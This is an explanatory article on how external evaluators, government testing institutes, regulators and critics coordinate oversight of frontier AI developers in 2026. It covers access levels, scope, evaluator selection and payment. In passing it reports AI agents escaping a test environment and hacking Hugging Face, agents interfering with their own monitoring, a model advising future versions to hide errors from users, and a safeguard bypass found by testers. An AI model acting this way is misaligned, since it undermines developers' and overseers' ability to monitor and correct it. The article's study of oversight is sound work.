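# How several outside parties coordinate their dealings with a single frontier AI developer

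## Who deals with a frontier AI developer from outside, and on what footing

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best-known examples. Many outside bodies deal with such a company. Some test its models before release, some enforce the law against it, and some campaign about it or report on it. They mostly work separately, and each sees only part of the company.

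In November 2026, OpenAI was dealing with an unusually wide range of outside parties. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named Apollo Research, METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), Transluce and Goodfire as organisations whose staff would work inside the company to examine its models and safeguards. The same day, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over a July incident in which the company's AI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, another AI company. At least eight states were already suing over harms they attribute to the ChatGPT chatbot, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government testing body, had examined a new OpenAI model earlier in the year. A coalition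 called Not For Private Gain was demanding that OpenAI's nonprofit answer for the July attack, and reporters and independent researchers were examining whatever the company published.

### Four footings

These parties are best sorted by footing, the basis on which each gets anything from the company. Evaluators, the outside organisations that test models or examine safety practices, get access under a contract, and government testing institutes get it by voluntary agreement. Regulators, attorneys general and legislative committees have legal powers. Campaign groups, independent researchers and the press have no right of access. One organisation can have more than one footing. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announced that six Apollo people would spend four months inside OpenAI, and Apollo's chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, has also testified in the U.S. Senate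 on misaligned AI.

An evaluator under contract wants evidence it cannot get from the public product and wants to publish its findings. In return, it offers the developer credibility. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says the company invites testers in because they can confirm its safety claims, catch what its own staff miss and build trust. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of frontier developers, adds that outsiders bring specialist knowledge that a developer may lack, such as in biosecurity.

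Evaluators have much less leverage. They can do little more than refuse a developer's terms, or accept them and complain in public. When NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* surveyed the field in autumn 2026, no law required developers to give evaluators access; the European Union's AI Act only recommends it. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the nonprofit AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power". The experience of SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, supports his claim. It agreed with OpenAI on five business days to test the Astra model before release, although 20 are often necessary according to a voluntary standard among evaluators. SecureBio cut down its plans, but then got only four days.

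An evaluator answers to its own board, funders and readers, but its contract also makes it answerable to the company it examines. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post about the test. An evaluator can depend on a developer without charging it a fee. METR has disclosed that getting access to unreleased models and some free computing "incentivize[s] a cordial relationship with AI companies", though it otherwise takes no payment from them. Transluce has at least arranged for its findings to go to a body above OpenAI's management. According to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive them unredacted.

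Government institutes test frontier systems so that ministers and officials can prepare for what those systems can do. According to *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, a state tester brings knowledge of national security threats that private testers lack, and feedback that a developer can act on before release. The institute's US counterpart is now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). OpenAI named both among its outside testers in a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit concerned with AI risk. Each institute answers to its own government rather than to a customer, but it needs the developer's consent for each test and cannot veto a release.

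GPT-5.5 showed the limits of that. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reported that UK AISI's experts found a general way around the model's safeguards in six hours. OpenAI said it had dealt with the problem, but UK AISI could not properly test the final configuration, and Transformer concluded that the public had only OpenAI's word for it. OpenAI also cited outside testers who had checked the fix, but they did so in campaigns that OpenAI ran itself.

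Attorneys general and regulators want the company to obey the law and repair any damage. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, California Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance and violates the state's Unfair Competition Law. He asks a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up the profits from them. Bonta answers to California's voters and has to persuade a court. OpenAI replied that he had singled it out over a problem common to every major laboratory, and that it would continue to share information with his office. Legislative committees can question witnesses in public and propose new laws.

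Despite these powers, a law officer may know little about the company's daily work, at least until a court orders disclosure. Bonta relied in part on what OpenAI had published in October about agents that interfered with their own monitoring. According to the Associated Press, he also complained that OpenAI's lack of transparency left the true extent of its violations unknown. Evaluators, by contrast, see internal records but cannot compel anyone to change anything, and this difference is a large part of the case for coordination.

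Parties with no right of access to a developer have to rely on publicity or on someone else's powers. In September, Not For Private Gain (2026) relied on others' powers, basing its argument on safety commitments that attorneys general had secured from OpenAI during the company's restructuring. Independent researchers offer expert criticism. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the four new assessors could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Journalists can embarrass a company, and their publishers can sometimes sue it. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) disclosed that the magazine's parent organisation was suing OpenAI. These groups answer to their members, donors and readers,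 not to the company.

### The developer at the centre

The developer usually deals with each party separately, and the parties have few direct links with one another. OpenAI, for example, made the first proposal for how outside assessors should examine it. In September it published four areas and seven principles for them, including time to fix findings before publication (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). It then reached four separate agreements with very different amounts of time and access, a disparity that Mother Jones complained about. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (thezvi) prints an account by Mikita Balesni, a safety researcher whom OpenAI had dismissed, who recalled outside auditors "negotiating with OpenAI over small improvements to access and scope".

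Some of this is ordinary prudence. A leaked model is a commercial loss and possibly a danger, and the Frontier Model Forum advises members to give assessors only the minimum information necessary. Someone testing a model's knowledge of biology doesn't need the records that a monitoring specialist wants. But as a result, only the company knows what every party has asked for and what each one got. The arrangement can also depend on very few people. Boise State Public Radio reported that Tomek Korbak, another of the three safety employees whom OpenAI dismissed, had been the company's technical contact for two outside evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack.

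Some outside parties have direct links to each other. Several evaluators have adopted AEF-1, a voluntary standard published by the AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group. SecureBio disclosed its four days under this standard. The British and American institutes have a memorandum of understanding. Anything one party publishes also reaches the others, which is how OpenAI's October findings ended up in California's complaint. But the Frontier Model Forum still lists protocols for sharing findings among the things the field has yet to develop.

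### Degrees of coordination

Coordination can mean three things here, and they demand very different amounts of trust.

The least demanding is exchanging information: one party tells another what it has requested, seen or found. A confidentiality agreement can forbid even this.

Parties can also divide the work, so that each takes a different model, risk or set of records. UK AISI does this on its own initiative by favouring areas where it will not duplicate efforts elsewhere. The developer can also assign the parts itself, so evaluators need not talk to each other. OpenAI has Transluce reviewing its tests of model alignment and METR examining one large training run, each under its own agreement. The drawback is that such a division covers only what the company agreed to open. In OpenAI's case, thezvi objected that none of the four assessments checks whether the company follows its own safety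 practices and commitments.

Outside parties act jointly when they run one test or inquiry together, or make one demand. Two METR staff and Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher from another nonprofit, investigated the Hugging Face attack as a single team. OpenAI gave them two days on site and later invited them back, for six days in all. A joint team needs access that all its members can use, and they have to agree on what the evidence means before they publish.

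### What a developer can share

The shallowest kind of access is through the same interface that customers use. It shows how the product behaves but reveals less about what the model could do, since a refusal may hide an ability that a determined user could still reach. Testers therefore ask for a version with the safeguards removed. The AI Security Institute considers this essential, along with being able to fine-tune the model (train it further on chosen examples).

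Outside testers can use a trained model without holding its weights, the numerical values that make it up. Developers guard the weights closely because whoever holds them can run the model, alter it and study its inner workings. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved at one moment in training. In June METR used a remote interface to access the final checkpoint of GPT-5.6 Sol and a version without guardrails, while the files stayed with OpenAI. METR also saw the raw chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers.

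Documents and conversations with staff provide evidence about the company as much as the model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argued that many risks depend on procedures, such as whether a company's monitors cover every use of a model and how its staff respond to an alarm. Prompting the model can't settle questions about these procedures, but accurate written answers may. METR's June package, for example, included OpenAI's replies to a questionnaire. Von Arx said employees "help you find your blind spots," and talking to them helps with questions that nobody thought to put in writing.

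For the November assessments, OpenAI promised something from each of these categories, including checkpoints, source code, training data, documentation and talks with researchers. It would provide these only "based on what each evaluation needs", as quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Anthropic sorts evaluators' access into tiers.

### Outside testing up to 2024

Early outside tests mostly took place around model releases. Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it let the Alignment Research Center, whose evaluation team later became METR, test early versions. The testers could not fine-tune the model and did not have access to the final version. In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, promised the White House that they would have their systems tested internally and externally before release. More voluntary commitments followed at the government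 summits at Bletchley Park that November and in Seoul in May 2024. In a progress report on the summit commitments, OpenAI (2025) cited its December 2023 Preparedness Framework, which guides how it releases its most advanced models. The British institute began building its testing team in November 2023. Within about a year it had published results on four large language models, run several tests before release and started joint testing with its US counterpart.

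As these arrangements developed, they drew complaints that access was brief and shallow. The British institute estimated that its quickest automated checks took one to two weeks from start to finished report and its deepest tests took several weeks, and it was considering whether to do most of its testing on similar models that were available earlier. Apollo Research later described outsiders as often seeing only the final checkpoint, shortly before the public did. Critics objected that some of the worst risks arise earlier, while a company is already using an unreleased model internally. Access did widen somewhat. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute in 2025 that outside assessors had received early checkpoints of its o3 model as well as the launch candidates. Apollo Research was still objecting in September 2026, arguing that testing final checkpoints could not have caught the Hugging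 Face incident, which began much earlier in development.

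## How evaluators are chosen and how the work is divided

No single evaluator could examine everything that a frontier developer does. METR, one of the best known, had fewer than 50 full-time staff in October 2026, while the leading developers employ thousands, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). So far, developers have mostly divided the work among evaluators themselves. They can divide it by the type of risk, the stage a model has reached, the claims in the developer's safety argument, or the function of the outside check, and each method leaves a different kind of gap. OpenAI's programme combines all four.

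### By risk and by stage

Before releasing GPT-5, OpenAI had outside organisations test it risk by risk. The risks OpenAI listed were working autonomously for long periods, scheming (covertly pursuing its own aims), deception, planning biological laboratory work and attacking computer systems. METR measured how long a task the model could finish, and SecureBio gave it a virology test. In July 2026 Apollo Research tested a later model, GPT-5.6 Sol, for strategic deception, scheming and sabotage, according to its *Scheming research*. CAISI has tested the cyber, chemical and biological capabilities of OpenAI's models.

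Dividing the work by risk suits evaluators, who tend to specialise, but some dangers can be found only by combining two specialisms. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how a CAISI team examined ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer on its user's behalf. The team found two security flaws but at first thought attackers could not use them because of the product's other protections. It realised the flaws were serious only after combining conventional computer security with knowledge of the weaknesses of AI agents, so two specialists on separate contracts could each have reported nothing alarming.

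The work can be divided by stage, from a model's training to its release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published two days after the November agreements, set out three stages. In research, the company trains and tests models in sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments). In internal deployment, its employees use them for practical work, and in external deployment, the company releases them to customers. A model must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage.

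OpenAI relies on different protections at each stage. Early on, when the company is less sure of a model's alignment (whether the model does what its developers intend), it depends more on sandboxing and monitoring, and later it depends more on alignment and on controls built into the product. Testing a sandbox therefore requires different skills and records from testing the safeguards customers encounter. Gaps are most likely at the handovers between stages. For example, an evaluator who sees only internal deployment can't tell whether the evidence from research justified letting the model out of the sandbox.

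### By claim and by function

A developer can also assign parts of its safety argument to outside evaluators. Constantin reported that OpenAI defines a safety claim as a specific assertion about a model that bears on its safety and that evidence can test. The claim should specify the risks and conditions it covers, its assumptions, and its limits. A safety case combines such claims into one structured argument that the company is adequately managing an activity's risks, and it must also state the remaining risk.

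This precision helps evaluators a lot, because they know in advance what would count against the claim. But the developer writes the claims. If it makes no claim about a risk, no evaluator is assigned to it, and evaluators can report favourably on every claim without anyone having examined the risk.

Function is about what the developer wants the outsider for. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) distinguished three functions:

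- **Confirmation** checks the developer's own tests and reasoning. Assessors may rerun a test, review whether it measures the right thing, or trace the argument from the results to the conclusion.
- **Robustness** assessments examine the same safety claims by methods that the assessor chooses, including deliberate attempts to defeat safeguards.
- **Supplementation** adds expertise or extra hands where the developer's own team is short of them. It has less to do with judging the developer's claims.

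OpenAI used confirmation when it launched gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download. The company had run experiments to find out how dangerous the model could become if someone retrained it for harm. Few outsiders have the computing power and expertise to repeat those experiments, so OpenAI asked assessors to review its methods and results instead. The review took several weeks and changed the final procedure. OpenAI published the recommendations it had adopted and its reasons for rejecting the rest.

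For ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, OpenAI used something closer to supplementation, adding professional judgment that its standard tests could not supply. A panel of experts tested their own biological scenarios on a version of the model that never refuses, and scored how much its guidance would help an expert like themselves compared with a novice.

These functions catch different errors. According to the Forum, a review of methods can find a badly designed test but can't find mistakes that arise only when somebody runs it. Rerunning the test can find those mistakes, but it requires a nearly identical model and complete documentation, which assessors often struggle to get. Confirmation in any form starts from the tests the developer chose. A robustness assessment is better able to find something the developer never thought of, though the field has few technical standards and results from different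 assessors are hard to compare. The Forum suggested that targeted confirmation may be enough for a model far from dangerous capabilities, but that one close to them may also need robustness tests.

A company can truthfully call all of this third-party assessment, so readers have to find out what an evaluator did before they can tell how much its involvement proves.

### What OpenAI said it wanted in September

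On 22 September 2026 OpenAI published its priorities and principles for outside assessors. The document's author was Lama Ahmad, who leads its work with external safety experts. It named four areas for assessment. The fullest account of them is in Punto Informatico's *OpenAI permetterà la valutazione dei modelli a terze parti*, an Italian news report:

- safety cases for training, internal deployment and external deployment;
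- critical safeguards, both inside the company and in released products;
- capabilities in the main risk categories, which are chemical, biological, cybersecurity and self-improvement;
- investigations of critical misalignment incidents.

The list combines claims, stages and risks. OpenAI wanted several assessors to cover it between them, taking different parts of the safety cases according to their expertise. It envisaged the assessments running in parallel for weeks or months.

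Within the safety cases, OpenAI wanted assessors to ask whether the evidence holds up, whether its training methods reward deception, and whether its team had followed the conditions that a safety case lays down. The last question concerns employees' conduct as well as a model's behaviour, and it became important when the November scopes came out.

OpenAI's seven principles cover clearly defined and agreed assessment requests, access in proportion to the task, transparent methods, competent and independent assessors, and responsible publication. Most outside evaluators would accept these in general terms. The hard part is deciding who determines what access is proportionate, which the principles leave to negotiation between a large company and a small evaluator.

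### The four assessments of November

The agreements OpenAI announced on 16 November cover only part of the September list. The first phase focuses on alignment and safeguards while models are being trained or used internally.

Apollo Research has the longest engagement with a stated length, with six people for four months. Its subject is whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions, which OpenAI calls subversion, and whether the company's safeguards would notice. thezvi quotes the four claims that Apollo will assess:

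- training did not encourage subversion;
- strong tests and deliberate provocation do not bring it out;
- models have not attempted it during internal use;
- the reasoning behind it would be detectable.

This divides the work by claim, and giving all four claims to one team makes sense because the third depends on the fourth. If a model could hide its reasoning, a clean record during internal use would prove very little. Apollo plans one report on training incentives and another on the remaining three claims. OpenAI already had reason to be concerned about training. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, the company had published findings that GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving advice during training that future versions should hide errors from users.

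METR's assessment covers a single training run, OpenAI's largest to use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts at a task. METR will look for misbehaviour, including any that OpenAI's own tests and monitors missed. It sets its own priorities within the run and can change course as it learns more. METR had proposed a broad survey of misalignment, and OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the agreed scope was narrower. METR had also asked to analyse internal incidents. There is only preliminary agreement on a second METR assessment, which would cover the systems that monitor models.

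Transluce will review OpenAI's alignment tests rather than look for misbehaviour itself. For six weeks from early December, it will assess the quality and scope of the tests that OpenAI runs after post-training, the later part of training that shapes how a model behaves. These tests are meant to detect behaviour such as deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model games the measure of success instead of doing the task. Transluce can also run some of its own tests on the available models. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow up in early 2027 with a broader assessment lasting about eight weeks.

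Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings. Its researchers will use the company's own software to help monitor and debug training runs. The findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who will use them to make safety improvements, but Goodfire will publish some of what it learns. thezvi welcomed the help but thought this looked a lot like contract work for OpenAI.

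In the Forum's terms, Transluce is mainly doing confirmation and METR is mainly doing a robustness assessment. Apollo combines the two, because it will weigh OpenAI's evidence for the claims and run its own tests. Goodfire's work, which adds expertise but not another verdict, is closest to supplementation. The four organisations are therefore not all answering the same question. If METR and Apollo both report good news, their findings will lend each other some support, since both are looking for misbehaviour that OpenAI might have missed.

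The parts of the work also depend on each other. For example, Apollo has to judge whether strong tests bring out subversion. If Transluce finds that some of OpenAI's tests are weak, Apollo would want to know before relying on them.

### Who covers what

The table compares the evaluators' announced scopes with the questions raised in OpenAI's September document and by its critics. A dash means the question is outside the evaluator's announced scope. The last column gives examples of other evaluators' work on OpenAI's models, possibly earlier ones.

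| Question | Apollo | METR | Transluce | Goodfire | Outside the programme |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did training encourage subversion? | Yes | – | – | – | – |
| What misbehaviour occurred in the largest reinforcement-learning run? | – | Yes | – | Partly, through work on training runs | – |
| Are the post-training alignment tests good enough? | – | – | Yes | – | – |
| Have models attempted subversion in internal use? | Yes | – | – | – | – |
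| Would monitors notice? | Yes | Partly; more under discussion | – | – | – |
| How capable are models in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity? | – | – | – | – | CAISI; SecureBio for biology |
| Do the safeguards on released products hold? | – | – | – | – | UK AISI; CAISI |
| What caused serious incidents? | – | – | – | – | METR and Redwood Research, for Hugging Face |
| How do test results affect release decisions? | – | – | Planned for 2027 | – | **Nobody yet** |
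| Did staff follow the conditions of the safety cases? | – | – | – | – | **Nobody** |
| Does OpenAI keep its public safety commitments? | – | – | – | – | **Nobody** |

Some of the empty cells are not worrying. OpenAI had less need for embedded evaluators of biological and cyber capabilities because government institutes and specialist nonprofits already test for them. The gaps in the bottom rows are more serious. NPR distinguished evaluations of what a system can do, how it behaves, and a company's safety protocols. The November programme is overwhelmingly about behaviour. As thezvi objected, none of the four evaluators has the job of checking whether OpenAI keeps its own commitments, which should be an evaluator's main job.

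*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) also treats such checks as central. It defines an audit as rigorous verification of a developer's safety and security claims, together with an evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards. OpenAI has commissioned some verification of its claims but little evaluation against standards. The Forum's three functions would not have revealed this gap, because its report expressly excluded broader auditing and assessments of regulatory compliance. A developer that used the Forum's list to plan its outside testing could perform all three functions well without anyone checking its conduct.

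OpenAI responds that this work is at an early stage. ITPro reported that the company called the November agreements a first phase, with further embedded assessments to follow. In a statement to NPR, carried by Boise State Public Radio, OpenAI said that embedded evaluations have no standards yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships and share what it learns. The planned Transluce follow-up supports this response somewhat, since it would cover how test results inform release decisions.

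There is also a scientific case for starting small. Anka Reuel, a Stanford doctoral candidate who studies AI evaluation, told NPR that widening an evaluation from a model to a system, and then to several interacting agents, adds many more sources of variation to the result. Narrow questions are more likely to get reliable answers, but a few such answers aren't enough to judge the company.

The lack of standards is a weaker excuse for not checking OpenAI's conduct, because an evaluator could use the company's own commitments as the standard. OpenAI had listed compliance with safety cases among its priorities two months earlier. The follow-ups it has described, on alignment tests and monitoring, would not examine its wider commitments. OpenAI may well have those assessed in a later phase, but it has not announced such an assessment.

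### Who picks the evaluators

OpenAI and Anthropic each choose who examines them, so an evaluator whose findings embarrass a developer may not be invited back. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that experts see this control over selection as a threat to evaluators' independence. Rumman Chowdhury, who heads the evaluation organisation Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that without standards, developers can control the access evaluators depend on and so gain leverage over what evaluators report.

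A developer's power lies more in setting the question than in choosing the evaluators, as the narrowing of METR's proposal shows. Few organisations can do this work, so a developer that wants credible evaluators has little choice. OpenAI does not appear to have picked pliant ones. Even thezvi, a severe critic of the terms, thought all four were good picks, and METR had already helped investigate the company's worst incident.

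The developer may also vet individuals. OpenAI must approve each member of Transluce's embedded team before the pilot starts, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflict-of-interest problems. Security screening is hard to object to when visitors will handle unreleased models. Letting the company under examination decide who has a conflict of interest is more awkward, because it could use that power to keep out a persistent critic. Transluce has some protection because it can take disagreements over its conditions to OpenAI's executives, and then to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

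Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, a French report of October 2026, describes four requirements that Anthropic has published for evaluators. They must have deep expertise, including an understanding of how a model might fake good behaviour in a test. They must be independent, with no stake in Anthropic and no financial or operational dependence on it. They must also have access that extends to training and safeguards, and be free to publish. When the report was published, six METR employees had just moved into Anthropic's offices on these terms, though Anthropic still decides who meets them.

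Governments could take over part of the selection by licensing evaluators. Fathom, a policy nonprofit, has proposed that governments authorise "independent verification organisations" to test whether AI companies meet safety criteria. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2026, includes the idea. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two related bills in September. One sets up a framework, and the other creates a state registry of AI auditors. Anthropic and OpenAI supported both bills.

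Fathom's chief executive, Andrew Freedman, argues that without government oversight, evaluators could come to depend on large developers for revenue and start approving whatever they see. A licence would set minimum standards of competence and independence that the developer did not write. It would do less to reduce the developer's leverage if the developer could still choose among licence holders, because evaluators would still have a reason to please potential clients. Licensing could also concentrate power if few organisations qualified. AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reported that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, welcomed embedded evaluators but cautioned against leaving oversight to a handful of entities.

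### Who pays them

OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, either directly or by subsidising their use of its models, though some decline the payment. It says that payment never depends on the results. The company argues that the field needs stable funding. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, agrees that money is a problem and told CNBC that evaluators need "a viable business model". But he also thinks that true third-party evaluation requires financial independence, and it is hard to have both.

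Transluce and its staff are taking no payment from OpenAI for their pilot, but OpenAI will cover the computing costs and provide devices and a temporary workspace. METR took no payment for its report on the Hugging Face incident. METR's recent assessment of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was also unpaid, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* in Tom's Guide.

METR can afford this because of its donors. In August 2026 it announced that donors had committed around $71 million over the previous six months, compared with total contributions of $13.6 million in 2024. Relying on donations has also raised questions about METR's independence. Critics, including former White House AI adviser David Sacks, point to its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR replies that it accepts no funding from AI companies or their executives.

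The consulting firm Accenture, by contrast, was already Anthropic's business partner when Anthropic named it as its first embedded evaluator in September. The two had a joint business group under an agreement announced in December 2025. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, is leading the evaluation work. Anthropic is funding the work directly, citing the work's importance and urgency, although it would prefer pooled or government money in the long run. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years.

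| | Transluce at OpenAI | METR | Faculty (Accenture) at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment from the developer | None for the pilot | None for the Hugging Face or Opus 5.5 work | Anthropic funds the work directly |
| Other support or ties | Computing, devices and workspace from OpenAI | Free computing and early access to models; critics cite ties to Anthropic's investors and staff | Joint business group with Anthropic |

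A firm as large as Accenture can supply many people quickly and would survive losing one client, whereas a small nonprofit that depended on Anthropic's fees might not survive a dispute with the company. But Faculty's findings could harm a partnership from which the rest of Accenture hopes to profit. The partnership matters because, as Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, told Reuters, evaluators are useful only if people can trust what they report. Anthropic's payments to Faculty are also hard to reconcile with its own requirement that evaluators have no financial dependence on it.

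On the day Anthropic announced the Accenture partnership, more than 100 AI researchers signed an open letter asking for embedded evaluators to be "meaningfully independent". The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, and numbered more than 200 by October. The letter's minimum conditions on money and ownership were that frontier developers should not own or govern the evaluator, and that the evaluator should have no other significant commercial business with them and accept no payment or reward that depends on its findings.

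OpenAI's stated policy on payment satisfies the third condition. Accenture appears to breach the second because of the joint business group, unless someone can show that the business is insignificant. Goodfire is a less obvious case. thezvi relayed a report in The Information, a technology news outlet, that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down. A refused offer breaks none of the three conditions, but an evaluator that might later sell itself to the company it examines has a reason to stay on good terms with it.

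The conditions also do little about evaluators' dependence on the developer for future access, which remains a source of pressure even when they refuse a fee. Venkatasubramanian asked what happens to an auditor's business after an unfavourable report, and a nonprofit can ask the same about its access. METR and Redwood admitted that they had worried about deterring developers from inviting evaluators in after serious incidents, and that this had shaped some of their judgment calls in drafting and editing the Hugging Face report, though they stood by its findings.

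### Moving between companies

Neither the terms that Transluce published nor the open letter's three conditions require a cooling-off period, which would make people wait before moving between a developer and an organisation that examines it. Under either, an embedded evaluator could join the developer's staff soon after signing off a report on that developer.

The closest thing to such a rule concerns work for rival developers. Reuters reported in October that evaluators and developers were discussing whether to bar people embedded at one laboratory from working at another at the same time. The aim was to keep trade secrets from reaching competitors. METR's embedded team at Anthropic already works behind an internal information barrier, and even METR researchers who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects can't see the team's work. These measures protect the developer's information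 but do little to stop the prospect of a job or a contract from influencing an evaluator's judgment.

A ban on the same people working at two developers at once could also make the shortage of evaluators worse. METR's six people at Anthropic are more than a tenth of its full-time staff, and it would have to find a separate team for any embedded assessment at OpenAI. A smaller organisation might have to choose one developer and leave the other to somebody else.

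## How much each party may see

After choosing its evaluators, a developer has to decide how much of the company each may see. Their access can differ greatly. In October 2026 METR's team at Anthropic could use many of the company's internal systems, while SecureBio was reviewing one chapter of an Anthropic report.

Developers have some good reasons to limit access. The main ones, according to *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026), are security and staff time. An evaluator who can retrain a model and study its safety filters learns how to defeat them, and a leak of that knowledge would help attackers. Even limited technical access can give away trade secrets. Log-probabilities, which show how likely the model rated each piece of text it produced, can reveal its size and architecture to someone who analyses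 enough of them. An evaluator that examines several developers might also unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. The developer's staff also have to set up accounts, supervise the visit and answer questions, and those with the right experience may not have time.

Access to trade secrets is particularly hard to agree on. A person familiar with the companies' past dealings told Reuters that information a company considers crucial intellectual property can also be relevant to a model's risks. A developer also has more reason to trust people with access to its systems if it has already seen their competence and discretion.

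### Three proposed levels of access

Charnock and colleagues wanted developers, evaluators and governments to be able to say precisely what access an evaluator had. They split access into what evaluators can do with the model, what the developer tells them about it, and how long they have.

The paper grades access to the model by depth. With black-box access, an evaluator can send the model prompts and read its answers, sometimes along with its chain of thought. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internals and the ability to fine-tune it on the evaluator's own data. With white-box access, the evaluator can fully view and change the model's internal states. The paper combines these grades with information and time to define three access levels, each including everything in the one before it.

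| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box, including checkpoints and versions without safeguards | System prompt, outline of training data, the developer's statements about its own tests, details of safeguards | At least 20 business days | Minor updates or low-risk models |
| AL2 | Grey-box, including fine-tuning and log-probabilities | Tool configurations, detailed methods of internal tests | At least 20 business days | Large jumps in capability |
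| AL3 | White-box | Full internal test reports, detailed breakdown of training data, rules for employees' access | More than 20 business days | Release decisions that depend on the results |

The levels are meant to define "appropriate" access, which the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice calls for but does not define. The Code mentions three standards that could count as appropriate, and Charnock and colleagues match each to a level: best practice (AL1), the state of the art (AL2) and more innovative methods (AL3). They admit that the Code is open to other readings. The Future of Life Institute (2026) cited their paper in its April comments on draft European Commission rules for proceedings under the AI Act.

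Calling AL1 "best practice" makes current practice sound better than it is. Apollo Research and UK AISI had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, while even AL1 requires 20 business days.

The argument for deeper access is that it reduces both missed dangers and false alarms. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer to a certain question once in 1,000 attempts. An evaluator who asks 100 times has about a 90% chance of never seeing it. An evaluator with access to the model's log-probabilities can calculate the chance of that particular answer directly. Fine-tuning can also bring out abilities that a model's safety training hides. False alarms should fall because evaluators with more time and background information can repeat a test that gave a surprising result and find out whether the test was at fault.

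The evidence is stronger for missed dangers than for false alarms. Charnock and colleagues cite experiments in which white-box methods exposed harmful behaviour that prompting had missed. But these experiments used open models, and when they wrote in January 2026, no outside evaluator had piloted white-box access on a closed model. They offer no comparable experiments on false alarms, only the reasoning above, which is plausible.

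More of one kind of access can't always make up for less of another. Some hidden flaws are very hard to find from a model's answers, even for an evaluator who has the full training data. Extra documents also help little if the evaluator has only three days to read them.

To limit the risks, the paper proposes safeguards that other industries already use. Evaluators can study a model through an interface while its weights stay on the developer's servers. Their accounts can expire automatically and give access only to the files they need, and the system can log their activity. The developer can keep the most sensitive documents in an on-site reading room, bind evaluators with confidentiality agreements and appoint one employee to deal with them, which also saves other employees' time. Charnock and colleagues conclude that AL2 is clearly feasible for developers.

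That is probably right, since developers have already granted most parts of AL2 at some point. But the case for the safeguards rests largely on analogy. The paper doesn't measure what they would cost a frontier developer or how many leaks they would prevent, and it concedes some of the more advanced privacy tools are still too inefficient to use reliably at scale.

The levels also cover only tests of dangerous capabilities, not the employee interviews or access to internal messages that evaluators need to examine how a company behaves. By the autumn, these were the main points of dispute.

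### The September pledges and Anthropic's tiers

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in an essay that AI companies bring outside evaluators inside. Anthropic promised its evaluators roughly the same access as an employee doing similar work. On 12 September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same, as thezvi recounts. Later that month more than 100 researchers signed an open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which also linked to posts on the subject by Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft.

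The White House accord that six companies signed in late September was weaker. According to NPR, the companies promised to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on assessing safety practices. A company could do that without giving any outsider the access its employees have.

On 15 October Anthropic announced how it would keep its own promise. According to Reuters, it is developing three tiers of access for evaluators. Evaluators in the first tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the second receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions. Those in the third have similar publication rights and also get employee-like access.

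METR is the only evaluator in the third tier. Its six people have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic also encourages its employees to share information with them as they would with colleagues who work on alignment, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*.

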